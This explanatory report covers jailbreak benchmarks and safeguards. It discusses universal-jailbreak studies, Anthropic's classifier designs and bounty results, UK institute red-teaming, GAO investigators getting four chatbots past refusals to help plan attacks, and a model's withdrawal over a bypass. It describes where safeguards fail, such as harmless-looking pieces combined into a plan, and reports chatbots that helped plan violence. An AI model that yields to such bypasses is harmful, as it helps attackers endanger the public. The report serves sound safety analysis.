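MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI, has an early version (v0.5) of a jailbreak benchmark. It measures the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's safety score on plain harmful requests and its score on the same kind of requests under attack. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average gap of 19.81 percentage points across 39 text systems. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* page shows that 35 of the 39 got a lower grade under attack, and none was graded above "Good" for resisting jailbreaks.

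The gap alone doesn't show which system is safer. A system whose score falls from 60 to 55 has a smaller gap than one whose score falls from 95 to 80, but the second is safer both times. This version also withholds the systems' names, so a buyer can't use it to choose between them. It covers only English and single-turn attacks, and MLCommons warns that its automated judge makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, argues that single-turn benchmarks systematically understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. It suggests a manual review of any model for which the success rates of single-turn and multi-turn attacks differ by more than 15 percentage points.

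In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested named flagship models from four developers on 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

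Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 that the expert chose, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For Claude and GPT, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, puts the cost at more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists. These figures assume a search with FAR.AI's tools, and a skilled attacker might pay less.

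The judge's errors probably make the counts for Grok and Gemini too low. If the judge missed 23.6% of harmful answers from every attack, an attack that worked on every request would score only 76.4%, barely above the 75% threshold. The judge must miss a smaller share for the strongest attacks, or so many could hardly have qualified. But some attacks that fell just short of the threshold may well have worked on most requests.

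One study found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, while the other got 620 harmful answers from it. The results are compatible because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and Franco also found that fixed disguises almost never worked on Fable 5. His adaptive attacks worked on only about one request in twenty, and each success required a prompt written for that request. A universal jailbreak would be far more useful to a criminal, who could reuse it for every step of a plan.

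## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), which Anthropic published in January 2025, describes the best-documented example of safety classifiers, a system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, because someone without scientific training who wants to build such a weapon needs detailed answers to many separate questions and can't tell which answers are wrong.

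### Rules, synthetic examples and two classifiers

The "constitution" in the name is a list of plain-English rules that sorts content into permitted classes, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. The list includes permitted classes so that the classifiers don't block everything that mentions a chemical.

A language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse then wrote requests in every class, with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers made more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added ordinary harmless requests from contractors. A developer can cover a new danger by changing the rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers.

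The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier checks the answer while the main model is still writing it. After each token, it estimates

P(the complete answer is harmful | its first k tokens)

and the system stops the answer as soon as this estimate passes a fixed threshold. In training, every opening stretch of a harmful answer carries the label "harmful", so the classifier learns to pick up early signs. The system can't take back a decision to stop, so the later part of training scores the classifier on its highest estimate so far and not only on its latest one.

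Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. If a jailbreak gets the main model past those words, the output classifier can still stop the answer several paragraphs later.

### The prototype

Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, to invite 405 people to attack a prototype. About 183 took an active part. They tried to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards.

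No participant got answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants submitted 113 reports, nine of which had answers to more than six questions. When the researchers counted only answers at least as detailed as an unprotected model's, the most successful participant had six across all their reports.

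A weapon needs every step to work. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a plan is only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source for the missing answers. Neither assumption is very realistic, and Sharma and colleagues offer their own version of the calculation only as an illustration.

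One reported attack did seem to succeed, because a programming error in the software around the output classifier let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A system that refused everything would withstand any length of attack, so this exercise provides little evidence about whether a usable product can be robust.

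### The usable version and the public challenge

The researchers then built a version that needed less computation, had many more rules about harmless content, and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the work, reports a test in which 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. The researchers had discarded prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, so 86% is not a typical success rate for jailbreaks.

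The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it affected chemists and their students more than most users. The false-refusal rate was higher, at about 1.74%, when the researchers used the same improved methods with the prototype's wider rules on weapons.

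From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a public demonstration of the system by trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system withstood the attacks for five days. In the last two days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

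The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weakness. But a hostile government could spend far more than a week on the problem and wouldn't report its success.

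The 4.4% figure measures resistance to prompts that already existed when the test began. The break shows that this is weak evidence of resistance to someone who has a week to find something new, as the person who broke the demonstration did.

### The 2026 successor

In the first system, one classifier received only requests and the other only answers, so they could miss exchanges that are recognisably harmful only when both are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that judges an answer alongside the request behind it. This took 50% more computation to run, so they then looked for ways to use it less often.

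A developer can screen requests and answers in two stages. The first stage uses a small amount of compute to check all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes anyway while writing:

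P(harmful) = σ(W·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, W and b are weights learned from examples, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The combination performed better than either alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

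The next table compares the versions. A serious break is an attack that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Added computing, relative to the old design | Serious breaks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, two separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
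| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in added computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The same post describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the old design in the table refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The 0.05% is also the share of all traffic that the system flagged during a month of trial use alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5. It therefore includes any real attacks, so the true rate of false refusals must be slightly lower.

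The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table, because serious breaks were so rare. If the new design had the same rate of serious breaks as the old one, testers would find three or four in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would still have more than a one-in-ten chance of finding one or none.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. The testers in the reward programme also found none for the two-stage version without the probe, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. So when one group of testers finds no universal jailbreak, a better-equipped group might still find one.

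Jailbreaks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 32.3% under one type of jailbreak and to 49% under another. An attacker may therefore end up with a much weaker assistant, although the researchers expect people to find jailbreaks that reduce performance less.

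### Missed attacks and false refusals

A developer chooses the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request or an answer. A stricter threshold misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless requests. Whether a stricter threshold is worthwhile depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful.

Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, so a million requests contain 100 harmful ones. Suppose also that a strict threshold blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, while a lenient threshold blocks 90% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones.

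| Out of a million requests | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Share of refusals that were correct | 1.0% | 8.3% |

With b for the base rate, TPR for the share of harmful requests blocked and FPR for the share of harmless requests blocked, the last row is

b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

Even at the lenient threshold, more than nine in ten refusals are mistaken, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. The strict threshold stops nine more harmful requests but refuses about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. It is the better choice only if a missed attack does more than 1,000 times as much harm as a false refusal. The strict threshold is therefore clearly worth using to block usable help with a nerve agent, but not to block a crude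 joke.

If one request in a hundred were harmful, the same change of threshold would cause only about ten false refusals for each additional harmful request caught. A developer could therefore reasonably use different thresholds for a children's homework helper and for an anonymous service that attracts people who want to misuse it.

It is easier to balance missed attacks against wrongly blocked requests when the system looks at users as well as single requests. Under the strict threshold, a harmful request is 99 times as likely to be blocked as a harmless one. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker who sends only harmful requests. If the system blocks a new user's first request, there is about a 1% chance that the user is an attacker. If it blocks the first two, the chance is about 50%, and if it blocks the first three, 99%.

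This calculation treats false alarms as independent, but some people trigger them repeatedly. A toxicologist asks questions every day that resemble forbidden ones, so a rule that bans anyone with three blocks would ban toxicologists along with attackers.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

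The time needed to break a system had risen sharply, though. The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second took a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. The institute expects a novice would have needed far longer.

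The comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it doesn't show that models in general became 40 times harder to break. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who the experts are, what tools they have and how much practice they've had. It also measures only the time needed to find the first break, not the time needed to copy it.

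Some of the variation is between developers. Davies says that recent models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours. The dollar costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* varied even more widely. In a public attack competition, models' scores on hard science questions, a measure of general ability, explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the large gains in robustness to deliberate spending on defences such as separate classifiers.

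In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is close to the seven hours in the earlier biology test, but the subjects differ, so the two times don't show whether defences had stopped improving. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, replacing some of the experts' work with computation.

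Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can run it without the classifiers, and the developer can't fix the downloaded copies.

### Why an insult can pass

Both of Anthropic's papers test classifiers on rules about weapons. A classifier trained only on those rules would not learn to stop insults or Holocaust denial, and it would have let through everything Grok posted on 8 July 2025. Such protection can be narrow in practice, too. Davies says the UK institute took about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, and about 10 minutes to find one for other harmful subjects. He says this is why a model can look very robust in its developer's safety report while people on Twitter quickly post its toxic output.

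A developer could write classifier rules about hate speech without any technical obstacle, and Anthropic describes the method as adaptable to any topic. Abusive messages are far more common than requests for nerve agents, so a larger share of the refusals would be correct.

Deciding what to forbid is the harder problem. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that models are easier to defend against misuse on subjects with few innocent uses. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask how to purify a restricted chemical at home, but novelists, historians and content moderators all work with hateful language. Some hateful remarks, like Grok's comment about a Jewish surname, also contain no offensive words. A classifier strict enough to catch those would block a lot of legitimate work to prevent a harm that is usually much smaller than the harm a weapon could do.

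Stopping an answer midway also helps less with abuse, because part of an insult can still be insulting, whereas part of a set of laboratory instructions may be useless. If a chatbot publishes only complete replies, as Grok does on X, its operator can avoid this problem by checking each reply before publishing it. xAI said in July 2025 that it had begun to block hate speech this way, but it didn't publish how much the filter missed or how many harmless replies it stopped.

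## Outside tests of public chatbots in 2026

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, covertly tried to get four public chatbots to help plan attacks. All four helped, each in under 12 hours. Unlike Franco in his attacks on Claude models, the investigators posed as ordinary users, so they faced whatever filters and monitoring the companies had added to their products.

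In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a company that sells security testing, had found that a small change to a popular prompt made ChatGPT produce graphic images. An ordinary user might make such a change by accident, whereas GAO's result took hours of deliberate work.

### Four chatbots and two scenarios

GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November 2026. It chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok using survey and web-traffic data on widely used American platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. They tested each chatbot once. GAO hasn't revealed which chatbot produced which plan, and it withholds its prompts so that nobody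 can copy them.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removal of information and account suspension. The investigators got past these with widely known techniques and obtained usable information from every platform. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

The 12 hours are hard to compare with the UK AI Security Institute's expert hours, which measure time spent searching for a universal jailbreak. GAO's investigators needed only one plan for one scenario, and "under 12 hours" is an upper limit on the total time they took to get it. They might have got past the safeguards in the first hour and spent the rest of the time asking for details.

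### Were the plans any good?

GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and called the plans "largely viable". Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said a bomb squad commander had read one set of instructions and confirmed the device would work.

The chatbots' answers also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one proposed date didn't match a scheduled event, and that other answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. Cybernews's *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) quotes Walsh as saying that the two chatbots given the bombing scenario were "free of hallucinations". The wrong date seems to contradict this, because press accounts indicate that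 only the bombing plans gave exact dates. He may have meant only the technical instructions.

Mistakes of this kind offer little protection, because anyone can look up the date of a public event or visit a place to check a map. An error in the technical instructions would be a bigger obstacle to a novice, but the bomb squad commander confirmed those instructions.

GAO's conclusion that malicious actors following the plans "could have caused grave harm" is a judgement about what was possible, based on expert opinion. GAO did not establish that an attack would have succeeded. It changed some checks for safety reasons and left some instructions untested, and it accepts that success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the chatbots supplied.

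### What the chatbots contributed

The investigators built the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added. GAO pointed to the description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack.

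Both can be right. A viable plan doesn't prove that the chatbot supplied the difficult parts, but a real attacker would also use other sources, so a test that banned them would be unrealistic. The most important factor is how much the investigators already knew. If they recognised bad answers and asked for better ones, a novice using the same chatbot might have produced a much worse plan.

Anthropic raised a related objection. GAO had no comparison with people working without a chatbot, so it could not measure capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak adds to other available tools. GAO itself says that the information "wasn't new" and that the chatbots combined it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", but it measured only the time taken with chatbots. IBTimes UK reports that when Anthropic asked about the advantage over an ordinary internet search, GAO answered that measuring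 any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

To measure the difference a chatbot makes, GAO could have given the same scenario to two groups of similar people, one with a chatbot and a search engine and the other with only the search engine. Experts could then have graded the plans they wrote without knowing which group each plan came from. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful.

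### Four successes in four tests

GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few tests for statistical significance and that its results do not support comparisons between the products. Some simple arithmetic shows how much four tests can establish. Let p be the chance that a team like GAO's gets a usable plan from a chatbot within 12 hours, and suppose that it is the same for all four. The chance of four successes in four independent tests is

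p⁴

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.47. Four successes would be unlikely if p were lower, so the test is fairly good evidence that such a team would succeed at least about half the time across products of this kind. The formula makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because investigators who have broken one chatbot may know better how to break the next.

The evidence for each chatbot is a single success, which by the same standard rules out only values of p below 5%. GAO's result might have come from a chatbot that such a team could break one time in ten or nine times in ten.

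Random assignment kept the investigators from choosing a scenario they expected a particular chatbot to fail. But each chatbot had only one run, so the products can't be compared: any difference between two plans might come from the chatbot, the scenario or luck. The results also don't distinguish a chatbot that failed after one hour from one that failed after eleven, because any failure within the 12-hour limit counts as a success for the attacker.

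GAO's result is therefore compatible with the large differences between developers that Timm and colleagues found a few months later, when they tried a fixed set of attacks on newer models.

### Older models and a replay

Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) identifies the versions that GAO tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. By the time GAO's report came out, all four companies said they had improved their products. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, SpaceXAI, which now operates Grok, said it had improved "every layer" of its technology, including training the model to refuse criminal requests when the intent is hidden.

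OpenAI sent the prompts behind 325 of the responses in GAO's test to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. OpenAI also said that three of ChatGPT's original responses had fallen short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts that had led to them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO's report does not verify OpenAI's results.

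The replay is a weak test of the new model, even if OpenAI reported it accurately. GAO's investigators worked on the older ChatGPT and could try something else when it refused. A replay sends the new model the prompts that eventually worked on the old one, and nobody changes them after a refusal, much like the fixed disguises that rarely worked in Franco's study. OpenAI's result is useful because it suggests that GAO's particular prompts would no longer work, but it doesn't show whether the same investigators would fail if they spent another 12 hours on Astra.

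Franco's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 suggests that we can't assume a newer model is harder to break. GAO could settle the question by repeating its test on current versions, ideally several times each.

Outsiders can't repeat GAO's test because they don't have the prompts. Anthropic asked GAO for any more detail that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO shared findings with companies that requested them, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

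### Three bad responses or one complete plan

The three ChatGPT responses that OpenAI conceded make up 0.9% of the 325 responses, if all three were among them. But GAO's single test of ChatGPT succeeded, so the success rate per test was 100%. The rate per test matters more to an attacker, because a refusal takes up only a little time.

Walsh described a similar exchange with a company he did not name. According to FedScoop, its representatives said that, of more than 300 GAO prompts, a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and a third had been redirected towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

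Those thirds leave almost no room for harmful answers. Either the company was rounding and a few dangerous answers fell outside its three groups, or some answers that looked harmless on their own became useful when the investigators combined them. The second possibility is harder to defend against. A safety classifier that checks each exchange separately could approve every piece of a plan, since questions about public events, buildings and shopping are normally innocent. To catch such a plan, the company has to check the whole conversation and perhaps several conversations from the same account.

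OpenAI's published rules already require something like this. Its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate elsewhere. Walsh doubts that current systems can do this reliably, and said that working out the reason behind a question is "currently beyond this technology".

### The time available to the companies

An attack that takes hours gives a company many chances to notice it. If a chatbot refuses a third of 300 prompts, that is about 100 refusals. A single refusal is weak evidence against a user, but a hundred on closely related and alarming subjects are a strong reason to review the account.

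The companies reacted late. One suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether these were safety measures or errors. Removing an answer after the user has read it does little good, since the user may have copied it. Suspending an account late can still keep the user from getting more help, and a company that also alerts the police might prevent an attack.

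SpaceXAI said that it moderates accounts according to risk, and that GAO's paid accounts in the United States were lower risk than free or foreign ones. This may partly explain why Grok let the investigators continue, but it is a poor defence of the result, because someone planning an attack in an American city may well live in the United States and can pay for a subscription.

Anthropic wrote that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can be defeated. That is a sensible approach, and one successful jailbreak doesn't refute it. But at least one layer has to act before the user has a usable plan, and none did in GAO's four tests.

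Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, has called for stronger safeguards before release and for companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement. Homeland Security News Wire mentions mandatory testing before release as a possibility.

### Breaks that ordinary users can stumble on

The failure Mindgard found in ChatGPT raises a different problem, because the prompt was already popular. People copy and adjust such prompts, so if a small change is enough to produce graphic images, some users may see them without trying to get past any safeguard.

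Mindgard has a business reason to look for alarming failures and publicize them. That is no reason to doubt that the images are real, but one striking example doesn't show how often ordinary users would get the same result. Mindgard's testers may have tried many changes before finding one that worked. A break counts as casual if people can trigger it by accident, even if it took a lot of work to discover.

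The expected number of casual breaks is

N × q

where N is the number of times people use a prompt or its variations, and q is the chance that one of those uses triggers the break. Suppose, for illustration, that people use a popular prompt ten million times and that q is one in 100,000. About 100 uses would then produce graphic images, though nobody had attacked the system. OpenAI could estimate q from its records of real use. Before release, a developer could make small changes to thousands of common prompts and count the failures. To be 95% confident that q is below one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 representative tries without a single failure.

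Such a test needs a lot of computation but little skill at attacking models. A test like GAO's needs people who try hard to succeed, and its most useful result is how long they take. A chatbot could do well on one test and badly on the other.

Sustained attacks and casual breaks also call for different defences. Monitoring accounts can help against someone who spends hours on an attack, but a casual break may happen on the first prompt, from a user with no history of misuse. A rule about illicit intent doesn't help either, because that user has none. To prevent casual breaks, the developer has to make the model behave well on ordinary inputs and their near variations, or check each image before the user sees it.

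Twelve hours of effort would deter most people who are bored or want an embarrassing screenshot, but would do little to deter someone who has been planning a mass killing for weeks. ABC News reports that, according to authorities in Florida and Canada, gunmen there have used AI to plan shootings. A long delay therefore protects least reliably where the possible harm is greatest, unless the company uses the time to intervene.

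A few offensive posts are much closer to casual use than to a planned attack. Writing an insult takes no skill or patience, and a chatbot that reads public threads will encounter insults even if nobody is trying to break it. Grok's remark about a surname in July 2025, for example, came in reply to an innocent question. GAO's investigators deliberately sought help with violence, so their success is poor evidence of how often a chatbot would make a remark like Grok's.

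## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic restrict Claude Fable 5 because researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model from all users, and the government kept the restrictions in place for 18 days. Both sides accepted that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but they disagreed about whether this was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model.

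### 9 June to 1 July

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic says the first, Claude Mythos 5, is better than any other model and nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Only selected partners in Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence programme, could use it. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had much stronger safeguards. When its classifiers blocked a request about hacking or biological weapons, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

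On the evening of 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about a bypass that Amazon's researchers had found, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*. At 5:21 pm Eastern time the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

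The government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved organizations.

### What Amazon's researchers got

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

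Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, read a copy of the research, and CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* gives her account of it. The researchers had asked three Claude models to review open-source code that was known to be vulnerable. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers used "a multistep and manual process" to get it to produce scripts for testing whether a fix had worked.

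Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. To check a repair, a programmer has to try to trigger the original flaw, so the test resembles an attack. The same script could help somebody attack an unrepaired copy of the software. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic had chosen to show her the research, but in an interview that Willison quotes, she said the company was not paying her.

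### The government's reasons

News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited laws allowing controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but gave no basis for the restrictions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes his choice of rule as odd, because the rule concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but he restricted access for all foreign nationals. The essay also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting a model, since the user receives only the answer. The company Legion Legaltech made a similar argument when it sued the government on 23 June.

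Officials explained elsewhere that the report of the jailbreak had come from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* collects other accounts from the American press. In one, officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. In another, a source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if officials spent most of that day discussing the bypass and set a deadline only at the end.

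Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same method. Evidence of this would have greatly strengthened their case, but it is unclear what they had. Anthropic said officials had never raised the subject with the company.

The most direct public explanation came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He added that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

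A government evaluation of the whole model would be a better reason for the order than one company's report, but Kessler didn't describe what the evaluation found, so it can't settle the argument. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers at CAISI have tested both the safeguards Fable 5 had when Lutnick restricted it and the improved ones, and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Even if that is true, officials could still have thought that a model this capable needed stronger safeguards than it had.

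### Would the same standard stop every release?

Anthropic replied within hours in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass.

Anthropic later said that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also said that at least eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. Dozens of security experts made a similar argument in an open letter on 15 June.

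These comparisons are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because weak models can find easy flaws too. A better test would use the bypass to look for flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 found them, the bypass would have unlocked the ability Anthropic was trying to withhold. If the classifiers blocked those requests, Anthropic would be right to call the bypass minor. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not reported this test.

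Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers, since every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. This is a convincing argument against a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal, because the UK AI Security Institute had reported six months earlier that it found even universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

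But the government never said that this was its rule, and a narrower one would have much less drastic effects. The government could restrict a jailbroken model only if the model would be too dangerous to release without its safeguards. *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, provides the main argument for such a rule. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 posed too great a cyber risk for public release. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so if people can easily get past them, they have something close to Mythos 5. The narrower rule could apply to Fable 5 and leave weaker models on the market, even if they were easier to jailbreak.

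How easily people could get past Fable 5's safeguards is therefore crucial, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic says that internal and external testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. CNAS points out that, according to Anthropic's model card, the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, the institute had extended it to longer tasks in which the model takes many steps by itself. Both statements can be true if the jailbreak worked on only some kinds of request. Even so, a hostile government could easily devote a few days of expert work to a jailbreak, and export controls are meant to stop such users.

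### Interested judges

According to AI Central, Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and largest investor, with more than $8 billion in the company, but it also sells competing models. Amazon stood to lose from the suspension as an investor but could gain as a competitor, so we can't tell from its motives whether its warning was sound. At least five other companies also contacted officials in the day or so before the order.

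Anthropic was judging its own product, as it had earlier that week. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release and posted screenshots of answers about explosives, hacking and psychological manipulation. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said that Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers, and that a true jailbreak would have to give meaningful help with something very dangerous.

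This sets a high bar for calling something a jailbreak. Under the usual definition, getting past any safeguard counts, however severe the result. If a developer counts only severe cases, it can report that nobody has jailbroken its model even when people regularly get past its refusals. By the end of June, Anthropic was using clearer language and described the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as "minor".

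Some outsiders agreed that Amazon's finding was minor at most. One was Techzine, whose article *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* admits to very limited knowledge of the details. The article is more critical of Anthropic's next step, a proposal for how the whole industry should classify jailbreaks.

### The safety margin

Anthropic calls the Amazon bypass minor because of where the company sets the boundary for blocking requests. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra zone the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

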